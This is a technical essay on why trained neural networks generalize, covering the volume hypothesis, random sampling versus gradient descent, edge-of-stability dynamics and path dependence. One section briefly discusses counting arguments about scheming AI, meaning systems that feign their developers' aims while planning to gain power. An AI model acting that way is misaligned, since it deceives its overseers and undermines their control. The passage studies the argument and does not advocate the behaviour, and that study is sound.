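The impossibility theorems do not settle the question for the networks people use, because they concern exact functions and very small or specially built models. A positive answer could resemble Vardi and Shamir's factor-of-two result. It would be a function that is chosen from the architecture and training procedure, depends on the data only through a simple rule, and approximately predicts which of several equally good solutions new runs will reach. Its predictions would have to hold on data not used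 to choose it. A proof that no such function comes within any fixed factor for networks of ordinary depth and width would show that the answer is no.

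## Whether gradient descent does better than random sampling

If the volume view is right, most weights that fit the training data also predict well, so randomly sampling weights until some fit would usually produce a good network. If good predictions depend on the training procedure instead, gradient descent should produce better networks than random sampling does.

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the "volume hypothesis", that SGD tends to find good solutions because they fill far more of the weight space than bad ones. In a toy problem with 11 training examples, they altered the loss to reward mistakes on five test examples, and obtained networks that fit all 11 training examples but got the five test examples wrong. This showed that bad solutions exist, although ordinary SGD did not find them.

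### Guess and check

The test draws random weights until the network gets every training example right, as in the lamp example. Repeating the procedure many times gives a random sample of the networks that fit the data. Researchers then compare the sample's average test error with that of networks trained by SGD.

Random sampling is limited by the number of draws it needs. If a network's answers were uniformly random, one draw in $2^n$ would fit $n$ examples with two categories. Fitting 16 examples would take 65,536 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. With ten categories, fitting 32 examples would take $10^{32}$ draws.

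Random networks can do better than coin tosses because of their simplicity bias. A network that computes the true rule always fits, so if one draw in a thousand computes it, guess and check takes at most a thousand draws on average, however many examples there are. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why this also helps guess and check generalize. If a draw computes the true rule with probability $p$, the learner tries only roughly $1/p$ rules, so the theory of small classes applies and the number of examples needed grows only like $\log(1/p)$. But for a complicated rule, $p$ can be far too small for the search to finish in practice.

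### Sixteen images of digits

Chiang and colleagues found that, with few training examples, guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. So did Pattern Search, a method that adjusts the weights without calculating gradients.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the tie between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 small convolutional networks that told the digits 0 and 7 apart, using 16 training images. When they drew the weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. When they started SGD from the smaller weights that developers normally use, it averaged 96.3 percent.

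Guess and check did not improve with smaller weights, because scaling a ReLU layer changes the size of the network's scores but not which score is highest. SGD is sensitive to the scale because large weights produce large scores, so the loss is already tiny when the network first classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training effectively stops.

Peleg and Hein also took networks found by guess and check at the usual scale and trained them further with SGD on the same 16 images. Every network already classified all 16 correctly, but average test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 percent. The better networks must therefore be rare among those that fit the training images, yet SGD reaches them.

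This comparison matches networks by training error, not loss, and SGD keeps lowering the loss after training error reaches zero. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's networks also had wider margins. Part of SGD's advantage may therefore come from its lower loss, which weakens the result as evidence about solutions with equal loss. Chiang and colleagues had tried to control for loss by comparing networks within narrow bands of it, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein reply that properly initialized SGD and guess and check reach such different losses that comparing them within bands is practically impossible.

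Because random sampling takes so much computation, most of their experiments stopped at 32 images. They ran one check with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7 and found the same trends. Coin tosses would have needed about $2^{128}$ draws to label all 128 correctly, and the check was feasible only because random networks fit this easy problem far more often.

### Counting networks without drawing them all

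Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's particles that have a given energy. They call this count the density of states, and the Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it without listing the arrangements. For networks, the corresponding quantity is $g(A, Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

The algorithm changes a few weights at a time. It accepts a change that leads from accuracies $(A, Q)$ to $(A', Q')$ with probability

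$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

If the new kind of network is a thousand times more common than the old one, the algorithm accepts the move once in a thousand tries. It therefore spends much of its time among rare networks, which ordinary sampling would never find. The true $g$ is unknown, so the algorithm starts with the same estimate for every kind of network. Each time it visits a network, it raises the estimate for that kind. Once it visits all kinds about equally often, the estimates are roughly in the right proportions, and the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments.

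Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this to a small network that separates points arranged in a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Yang and colleagues (2026), including Zhang, then combined the approach with methods for simulating molecules and used larger datasets. According to Pakman and colleagues, they found that in many models the most common low-loss networks predicted about as well as carefully optimized SGD, or better. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

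Pakman and colleagues noticed that the conflicting studies had used very different amounts of data, and they tested amounts in between. They trained networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to 1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten categories. A single estimate with 300 or 600 images took 274 to 645 hours. The table averages their results over three networks and two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

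| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all images | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

Gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrinks from about 27 points to 11. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training procedure matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile the findings of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues.

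The averages make the trend look clearer than it is, since SGD's lead grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases. The lead also shrinks partly because every method makes fewer errors with more data. Full-batch gradient descent made about 39 percent fewer errors than random sampling with both 30 and 300 images, and 37 percent fewer with 600, so by this measure its advantage hardly changed. Even 600 images is only 1 percent of the MNIST training set.

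### Width and depth

Larger networks usually generalize better when SGD trains them. If volume explains this, random sampling should also improve with size.

| Study | Random sampling in wider networks | Random sampling in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | Almost no change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, 1 and −1 weights | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |

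In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, and they credit SGD for the gain. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check and no better with SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) proves results for a simpler case, recovering a matrix from some of its entries by matrix factorization. Guess and check generalizes better as the number of factors grows, but worse as the factors get wider. The paper describes the result for width as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

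A 2 × 2 matrix gives some intuition for both results. Suppose the known entries are $w_{12} = 2$, $w_{21} = 3$ and $w_{22} = 1$, and the hidden matrix has rank 1, so the missing entry must be $2 \times 3 / 1 = 6$. If the learner multiplies a single random column by a single random row, every product has rank 1, and any product that fits the known entries gives 6. With wider factors, each entry is a sum of many random terms. At the usual scaling, the four entries become almost independent draws from a bell curve, so the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth, and the learner's answers scatter around 0. Gradient descent from a small start suffers less from this problem, since it tended toward low rank even when Gunasekar and colleagues used full-width factors in their experiments.

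Extra factors help because each multiplication by a random matrix tends to stretch some directions more than others, so after many multiplications one direction dominates and the product is close to rank 1. This helps only because the hidden matrix has low rank.

### The odds of drawing a trained network

Another approach is to estimate how much of the weight space around a trained network behaves the same way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume, weighted by how likely random initialization is to produce each point. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the chance of drawing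 a network in that region at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

The volume depends on how far the network can move in each direction, raised to the power of the number of parameters. A direction in which it can move 1 percent further counts about 21,000 times as much with 1,000 parameters, and about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much with 31 million. A few unusually flat directions therefore make up nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample the flatter directions more often and correct for doing so, which raises their estimates enormously. They say it is still unclear how close these estimates are to the true volume.

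A tiny probability is not evidence against the volume view, because training restricts the choice to networks with low loss, and only the relative volumes of those networks matter. Scherlis and Belrose therefore compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to do badly on some held-out images while fitting the training data. This "poisoned" network had the smaller volume, as the volume view predicts.

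*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) makes a more demanding comparison, between networks trained on different amounts of correct data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images classified 97.7 percent of test images correctly, and one trained on 60 images classified 67.5 percent correctly. The first network also fits the 60 images, but the low-loss region around it, measured on those 60 images, has much less volume than the region around the second.

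So the best solution to the small problem does not have a large volume, which contradicts the idea that solutions with larger volumes predict better. The result does support the idea that training favours large volumes, since training on 60 images never produced the better network. When Fan and colleagues added data, the regions around poor solutions shrank faster than the region around the better one, until the better solution's region was the largest.

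The pattern failed on a spiral problem and on modular arithmetic, where some networks that training found had smaller volumes than others that fit equally well. Fan and colleagues reply that there may be many of these small-volume solutions, with a large total volume. They may be right, but the method cannot check this because it measures the volume around one network at a time. In modular arithmetic, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500 barely changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume shrank. A process that sampled low-loss networks in proportion to volume would seldom move from a large region to a much smaller one. Weight decay could be responsible for this move, since Fan and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay.

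### Two claims with one name

These studies appear to conflict partly because they test different claims. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis as a claim about weight space, namely that among settings with no training errors, those that predict well take up a large volume. Fan and colleagues define it as a claim about training, that gradient descent is biased toward large volumes. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of a claim about training. They think the strong version, that training draws from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. In the weaker version, the chance of ending in a region is proportional to that region's share of the starting distribution.

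Whether training favours solutions that occupy large volumes is a separate question from whether those solutions predict well. In Fan and colleagues' image experiments, training favours large-volume solutions, but those with the largest volumes predict badly when data are scarce. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, neither claim holds, because the typical network that fits the data is mediocre and SGD does not end at a typical one.

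Pakman and colleagues suspect that the volume hypothesis is not a fundamental explanation. Whether a network predicts well depends on the new data as well as on the network, so the volume of "good" solutions is undefined until someone chooses test data. Simplicity bias is a property of the architecture and the distribution its weights are drawn from, and they argue that the volume hypothesis follows from this bias when the true pattern is simple.

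### Counting arguments about deceptive AI

The same dispute affects an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument, discussed in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that schemers could have a wide variety of goals while other systems must have benign ones, so more of the possible systems are schemers. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere than succeed. Defenders answer that developers had already found methods that avoid overfitting, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. If training resembled random sampling, the relevant count would be of weight settings, and a count of goals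 could be badly wrong in either direction. For the single neuron that predicts a lamp, four rules fit the two examples, but 72 percent of the fitting weights produce "always off". Peleg and Hein's results suggest that even a count of weight settings can mislead. But their networks departed from it toward better test accuracy, which doesn't show whether larger systems would depart from it toward honest goals, and none of these studies measured the volume of schemers.

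### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared gradient descent with random sampling on a network of ordinary size, with ordinary weights and a full training set. The experiment would need a task on which networks with the same loss behave differently, as with the transformers that learned either to nest parentheses or to count them. Researchers would train many networks, sample others at the same loss by a method that does not follow gradient descent's path, and compare how often each behaviour appears in the two groups. Matching by loss would remove the margin advantage that complicates Peleg and Hein's comparison, and repeating the experiment with more data would show whether the frequencies in the two groups converge.

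The second set is hard to draw. Guess and check would never finish, and the Wang–Landau runs took weeks with 600 images. Gradient descent with carefully chosen noise would in principle draw from the right distribution, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long. They suggest instead estimating how much of the starting distribution leads to a given trained behaviour, which would give almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Someone could then compare that probability with the volume of the region where training ends.

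## What explanation by an optimum loses when training never settles

Any estimate of where training ends assumes that training settles somewhere, and so does any explanation that the weights minimize the loss, the norm or some other quantity. In the model with two weights and one data point, the weights approach (1, 2) and stay there. But many large networks are still changing when the developer stops the run, and some would keep changing however long the run lasted.

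### Steps that jump across the minimum

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, so it can overshoot. On the loss $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so each step jumps across the minimum at zero and lands slightly closer to it. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so each step lands further away. Gradient descent converges on this loss only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 at this step size.

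The two-weight model's loss has a curvature of 5 in the direction (1, 2), so training converges only if the step size is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, a run from (0, 0) jumps to (2, 4), where the model predicts 10 instead of 5, and the next step takes it back to (0, 0). The run alternates between these two points forever, with a loss of 12.5 at each, and never reaches the solution (1, 2), which is their average.

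A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the curvatures change as the weights move. The largest curvature is called the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training many kinds of network by gradient descent on all the data at once. It rose steadily until it reached $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods, even though one might expect useful training to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

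A developer could avoid this instability only by using impractically small steps. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained an image classifier with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the stability limit throughout training would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

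They also tested what keeps the sharpness from rising further. They trained a network with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. After 6,000 steps they cut the step size by a third, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit. The loss function was the same before and after the cut, so the step size was what had kept the sharpness from rising.

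The exact limit applies only when each training step uses all the data. With random batches, larger steps and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness does not always settle, and nobody can calculate its level from the step size and batch size.

### How the oscillation corrects itself

On a loss with constant curvature, jumps that grow once keep growing. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why networks recover. They describe a cycle with four stages:

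1. While the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, ordinary descent raises it. Damian, Nichani and Lee assume this tendency and do not explain it.
2. Once the sharpness passes the limit, the weights jump back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and the jumps grow.
3. The large jumps push the weights toward places where the sharpness is lower.
4. When the sharpness falls below the limit, the jumps shrink, and the cycle starts again.

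The third stage follows from the slope at a point that lies a distance $x$ from the centre of the oscillation, in the sharpest direction $u$:

$$\nabla L(w + xu) \approx \nabla L(w) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

Here $S$ is the sharpness at the centre $w$. The second term changes sign when the weights jump to the other side, so it largely cancels over two steps. The third term depends on $x^2$, so it points the same way on both sides. Stepping against it lowers the sharpness by an amount that grows with the square of the jump.

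The model that predicts $abx$ goes through the last three stages once. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, and with a step size of 0.5 the sharpness limit is 4. Suppose a run starts at $a = 2.06$ and $b = 0.51$, near solutions with a sharpness of about 4.5. The error changes sign at every step and at first grows by 20 to 25 percent per step. By the 13th step, the loss has risen from about 0.001 to 0.08. But finite steps also narrow the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$, so the weights drift toward flatter solutions until the oscillation dies out. The run ends at about (1.80, 0.56), where the sharpness is about 3.5.

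Nothing in this small model pushes the sharpness back up, so the run settles. In a network, descent keeps raising the sharpness, so the cycle can repeat. Damian, Nichani and Lee show that a simplified version of their equations has the same form as a predator-prey model. In the simplified equations, high sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation reduces the sharpness.

Training at the edge of stability can still end at a fixed point. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which the loss oscillates and then converges, and proves that the final sharpness is close to $2/\eta$. One can then still ask which minimum the run reached, though the step size has already ruled out the sharper ones.

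### Descent with a limit on sharpness

The oscillation suggests a way to restore the optimum. Damian, Nichani and Lee argue that gradient descent at the edge stays close to the path of a different procedure, which lowers the loss subject to a constraint:

$$\min_w L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(w) \le 2/\eta$$

Their theorem covers one unstable direction and a limited number of steps, and it does not prove that training reaches the constrained minimum. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extended the idea to any number of unstable directions by describing the average position of the weights and leaving out the individual jumps. With one unstable direction, their central flow is

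$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the jumps. Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation is gradient flow. At the limit, $\sigma^2$ is just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising. Geometrically, the flow removes the part of the downhill direction that would raise the sharpness. If downhill is (3, 4) and the sharpness rises fastest along (1, 0), the flow moves along (0, 4).

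Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent in weight space, while gradient flow drifted away once the sharpness reached the limit. The loss falls smoothly along the central flow, so the jumps account for the short-term rises in the loss during training. Barrett and Dherin's penalty on steep slopes, which corrects gradient flow for finite steps, helped a little while the sharpness was below the limit but failed once the sharpness reached it, which is when most of the discrepancy arises. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the central flow informally and report that it is less accurate with large steps and with the usual loss for classifiers.

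Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found a setting in which the central flow emerges as a limit. He writes the loss as $g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ has a valley of equally good minima and $\varepsilon h$ is a slight tilt along the valley floor. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, gradient descent approaches a flow that moves down the tilt but stays where the sharpness of the valley is at most $2/\eta$. The jumps, the self-stabilization cycle and the drift along the valley happen on separate timescales, on the order of 1, 100 and 10,000 steps when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001.

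A near-tie can be pictured as a valley with a slight tilt. All points on the valley floor have the same $g$, but the tilt makes the loss slightly lower further along. In Berthier's smallest example, the valley gets sharper in the downhill direction. With a step size of 0.3, the weights move along the floor until the sharpness reaches about 6.7 and then stop, although the loss is lower beyond that point. The weights moved because of the slight difference in loss and stopped there because of the step size.

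Berthier calls his results conjectures with strong evidence, because his method matches terms of different sizes without bounding the error. He also has to assume that the sharpness stays within the limit, which fails in artificial examples. On the loss $\frac{1}{2}yx^2 - \varepsilon y$, a run that starts exactly at $x = 0$ stays there and never oscillates, so the sharpness $y$ grows without bound.

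Other models published in 2026 follow the jumps more closely. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod and tracks its midpoint and extent. Regis and Chewi report that it is more accurate than the central flow on toy problems and equally accurate on networks. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses separate equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The limit of $2/\eta$ then follows from the equations, whereas the central flow imposes it.

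| Model | What it tracks | When training first reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average position and average size of the jumps | Averages out the cycles |
| Rod flow | Midpoint and extent of two consecutive settings | Original version inaccurate, according to Marion; the later version tracks it |
| Edge flow | Centre, direction and size of the jumps | Reproduces the overshoot in sharpness and the spikes in loss |

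The later version of rod flow comes from Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, who derive both flows from one function of two consecutive weight settings, which Litman introduced the same year:

$$A(w, w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w - w'\|^2$$

The slope of $A$ is zero wherever gradient descent stands still and wherever it alternates between two points. In the two-weight model with a step size of 0.4, gradient descent can alternate between (0, 0) and (2, 4), although neither setting minimizes the loss. In the derivation, training moves the midpoint of the two points downhill on $A$ and the size of the jump between them uphill, so $A$ is an objective that training doesn't minimize.

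A critic of explanation by the loss is right about three features of the constrained problem. Its limit comes from the step size, which is not part of the loss. It describes an average of the weights, and the saved weights lie to one side of that average. The saved weights also have a higher loss than the average, by about $x^2/\eta$ if they are a distance $x$ from it and the step size is $\eta$. This difference is 0.01 when $x$ and $\eta$ are both 0.01.

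The limit on sharpness rules out some solutions but doesn't rank the rest. In the two-weight model, every solution has a sharpness of 5, so a step size below 0.4 rules out none of them. In the model that predicts $abx$, a step size of 0.5 allows every positive solution with $a$ between about 0.52 and 1.93. The run above ended at $a = 1.80$ because of where it started and how far the oscillation moved it.

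### Weights that keep moving

Theorists often judge a training method by whether it finds a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two large networks, an image classifier on ImageNet and a transformer on a large collection of text. The training loss levelled off, but the slope did not approach zero.

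Whether the slope shrinks during training depends on the task. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that it shrank as expected on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, provided the optimizer was good. It hardly fell for GPT-2, and on ImageNet it rose while training was still making progress.

Some networks have no stationary point for training to reach. Many networks rescale their internal signals so that the size of certain weights doesn't affect the output. If the loss also includes weight decay, shrinking those weights always lowers it, so the slope is never zero unless they are all zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves this and shows that the small constants added to the rescaling in practice create stationary points, but ones far too sharp for gradient descent to settle at with ordinary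 step sizes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore study how the weights are distributed over a long run. In the two-weight model with a step size of 0.4, the loss is stable but the weights never stop moving. They are at (0, 0) half the time and at (2, 4) the other half, and further training does not change these shares. Mathematicians call such a distribution an invariant measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the distribution of a network's weights approaches one that further training leaves almost unchanged.

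With random batches, a setting's loss alone determines how often the weights visit it only if SGD's noise is equally strong in every direction. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto argued in 2018 that the noise in deep networks is far from equal across directions. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and the noise has four times as much variance in the first weight as in the second. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal loss, but the weights spend more time near (1, 0). How often they visit a setting depends instead on a different function, proportional to $\frac{1}{4}w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which Chaudhari and Soatto call a potential.

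They also concluded that SGD's most likely paths in deep networks resemble closed loops, called limit cycles, rather than random wandering around a minimum. Loops can arise when the direction of strongest noise is at an angle to the directions of greatest and least curvature, which tends to make the weights circulate in one direction.

Saying that training minimizes the potential on average keeps the optimum, but explains little unless we can calculate the potential from the loss and the noise. The potential is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of how often the weights visit each setting in the long run. Without that calculation, it comes close to the trivial objective that is lowest wherever training goes.

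A distribution over solutions is still useful because a researcher can test it against many runs, but it doesn't explain why the developer ended up with A. If a single run visits both A and B, the distribution gives the share of time the run spends at each. Which one the developer gets depends on when the run stops.

The starting point can matter too. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, warn that training will not generally have a single long-run distribution over weights, so time averages from two random starts may differ. They propose studying the learned function instead, and say that some of its statistics can settle into the same distribution from any start. That would help explain why separately trained networks have such similar test accuracy, but not why two of them work differently inside, or why they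 give different answers on unfamiliar inputs when the settled statistics don't capture that difference.

### Stopping before the end

Early stopping also ends a run before it settles, and developers may choose it because error on held-out examples has begun to rise. In linear regression with many weights, early stopping affects some directions more than others. With suitable axes, the loss splits into one term per direction, $\frac{1}{2}s(w - w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best weight and the strength $s$ measures how much that direction matters to the predictions on the training data. Gradient flow from zero covers the fraction $1 - e^{-st}$ of the distance to $w^*$ by time $t$.

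Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights, covers the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. The table compares gradient flow at $t = 10$ with ridge regression at $\lambda = 1/t = 0.1$. The last column gives the $\lambda$ at which ridge regression would match gradient flow exactly in that direction.

| Strength of the direction | Learned by gradient flow | Learned by ridge regression | Exactly matching penalty |
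|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 91% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.095 |

Gradient flow and ridge regression are closely related. Alnur Ali, Zico Kolter and Ryan Tibshirani proved in 2019 that, with $\lambda = 1/t$, the expected error of gradient flow in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. But an exact match requires a different penalty for each direction, $s/(e^{st} - 1)$.

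Early stopping matters most for solutions whose losses are nearly tied. In a direction with a strength of 0.0001, a weight that is wrong by 1 adds only 0.00005 to the loss, and gradient flow takes until about $t = 7{,}000$ to halve that error. A run that stops at $t = 10$ leaves the weight almost where it started, so two runs that start at different points in this direction end with nearly the same loss but different weights.

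The penalty can reproduce both runs only if it increases with distance from each run's own starting point. The optimum still describes the result exactly, but its definition must include the stopping time and the starting weights.

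## Explaining by the end state or by the sequence of causes

An optimum defined partly by the starting weights already includes some of the run's history. An explanation of why training ended at solution A rather than B can either show that training would have reached A from almost any start or trace the events that led this particular run to A. Biologists use both kinds of explanation, and philosophers have studied the difference most closely in the case of the equal numbers of males and females in many species.

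### Fisher's argument about sons and daughters

In some species, every animal has one father and one mother. If 100 males and 300 females of such a species have 600 offspring, each male has 6 on average and each female has 2, so a son gives his parents three times as many grandchildren as a daughter does. If some parents tend to have more sons and pass on that tendency, males become more common. When females are scarce, parents of daughters have the advantage. The ratio therefore moves toward 1:1 and stays there. R. A. Fisher made this argument in 1930.

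Sober (1983) named this kind of explanation in *Equilibrium explanation*. It shows that a system would have reached its present state from almost any starting point. For example, it makes no difference to a population's present sex ratio whether the population once had 10 percent males or 80 percent. Angela Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the everyday example of a cup of coffee that is at office temperature because it has been in the office for hours, however hot it was at first.

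The range of starting points that lead to the same end state can be wide or narrow. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* reports that Sober calls an equilibrium global if the system reaches it from any initial conditions, and local if it does so only from a certain range. The narrower the range, the more an explanation by the end state must specify about the initial conditions. If the system could reach the equilibrium only from its actual initial conditions, the explanation would need as much information about them as a causal history does.

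The argument also depends on conditions, which in Sober's *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* include random mating and differences between pairs in their mix of sons and daughters. Sober stresses that such a model predicts what happens if its conditions hold, not how often they hold in nature. When brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, as in some parasitic wasps, selection favours many more daughters than sons.

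In Fisher's argument, sons and daughters bring equal numbers of grandchildren when the sex ratio is 1:1, so no pair gains by changing its mix. The population is at equilibrium whether every pair has equal numbers of each or half the pairs have only sons and half only daughters. The argument explains the ratio but not which of these arrangements produces it, just as loss reduction doesn't explain which of many equally good solutions training selects.

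### Whether an equilibrium explanation is causal

Sober argued that Fisher's argument is not a causal explanation, because a causal explanation has to identify what actually brought the outcome about. Fisher's argument covers many possible histories without identifying which one occurred. In a line that Pendergraft quotes, Sober writes that "disjunctions of causal scenarios will sometimes fail to say what the cause is."

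Pendergraft agrees that Fisher's argument doesn't list the actual causes, but he thinks it still gives causal information. It describes the constraints that drive the population toward equal numbers of males and females, and any history of that population had to satisfy them. He gives up the idea that more causal detail always makes a better explanation, since knowing the sex ratio in every past generation would add nothing to Fisher's answer.

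Another reply is to identify what would have changed the outcome. If a son took twice the resources to raise that a daughter did, selection would settle at two daughters for every son, so the ratio depends on the relative resources each sex requires, even though it doesn't depend on the starting ratio. Many philosophers count this dependence as causal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, sides more with Sober, arguing that many models of optimal traits are highly idealized equilibrium explanations that do not accurately represent the causes at work.

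For networks, it matters little whether an equilibrium explanation is called "causal", because the two sides agree about which changes would affect the outcome. In the model with two weights and one data point, every run ends at about (0.998, 1.996), wherever it starts, if the learning rate is 0.1 and weight decay shrinks both weights by 0.1 percent at every step. If the decay applied only to the second weight, every run would end at (5, 0). An equilibrium explanation can therefore leave out the starting weights, but it must include the rule that draws the weights to one place.

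### Contingency and how to test for it

By contrast, a causal-sequence explanation can explain why two populations of *Cerion* snails grow similar shells in different ways, because only their history accounts for the difference. Biologists call such outcomes contingent, and the philosopher John Beatty pointed out in 2006 that they use the word in two senses. It can mean that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, or that the outcome depends on which earlier state the process passed through. Eric Desjardins later distinguished dependence on where a process begins from dependence on the path it takes afterwards.

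In training, a researcher can test directly whether the starting weights, the order of the data or the noise affects the outcome by varying one of them and keeping everything else the same. The table gives the two-weight model's prediction for the new input (1, 0) after 10,000 steps.

| Training procedure | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 2.6 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | 1.0 | 1.0 |
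| Gradient descent with a random nudge of about 0.01 to each weight at every step | Scattered around 1 | Scattered around 2.6 |

The answer gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts, so it needs a historical explanation. With weight decay, an equilibrium explanation is enough. With random nudges, the starting point explains where the answers are centred, and the particular nudges put a typical answer about 0.9 from that centre.

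Whether an equilibrium explanation works depends on which outcome the researcher wants to explain. Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers reached nearly the same test accuracy in different regions of weight space, so such an explanation may account for their accuracy but not for which region each one reached.

### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* applies the same distinction to machine learning. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly alter how the final model generalizes, and a theory of the model's biases has to follow the order in which it learns things. If path dependence is low, one can reason from a fixed preference over solutions and ignore the path training took.

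Hebbar and Hubinger break the idea into eight properties that researchers could test separately. These include how much runs with different seeds vary, whether the runs fall into distinct clusters, whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one, how strongly early interventions affect the result, and whether structures that form early survive. The last property is whether a formula could rank two finished solutions without working through the stages of training. They suspect that the eight tend to correlate, but say this is unproven.

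The result of training may depend on the starting weights even when it doesn't vary between random seeds. Suppose a network reaches solution B only if 50 particular weights all start positive. With random signs, that happens about once in $10^{15}$ runs, so every run a researcher sees will end at A, with no variation between seeds. Yet a programmer could easily set those 50 signs by hand, and the network would then end at B. Rerunning with new seeds tests only typical starts, so a test for path dependence should also include deliberate changes.

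The degree of path dependence may differ between training procedures. One researcher who replied to Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited induction heads, parts of language models that continue repeated patterns. They form suddenly and at about the same point in training in models of many sizes, which is evidence against path dependence. Another researcher cited work in which runs with different random seeds gave quite different results, and argued that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of machine learning as a whole. Hebbar and Hubinger's side accepted this point.

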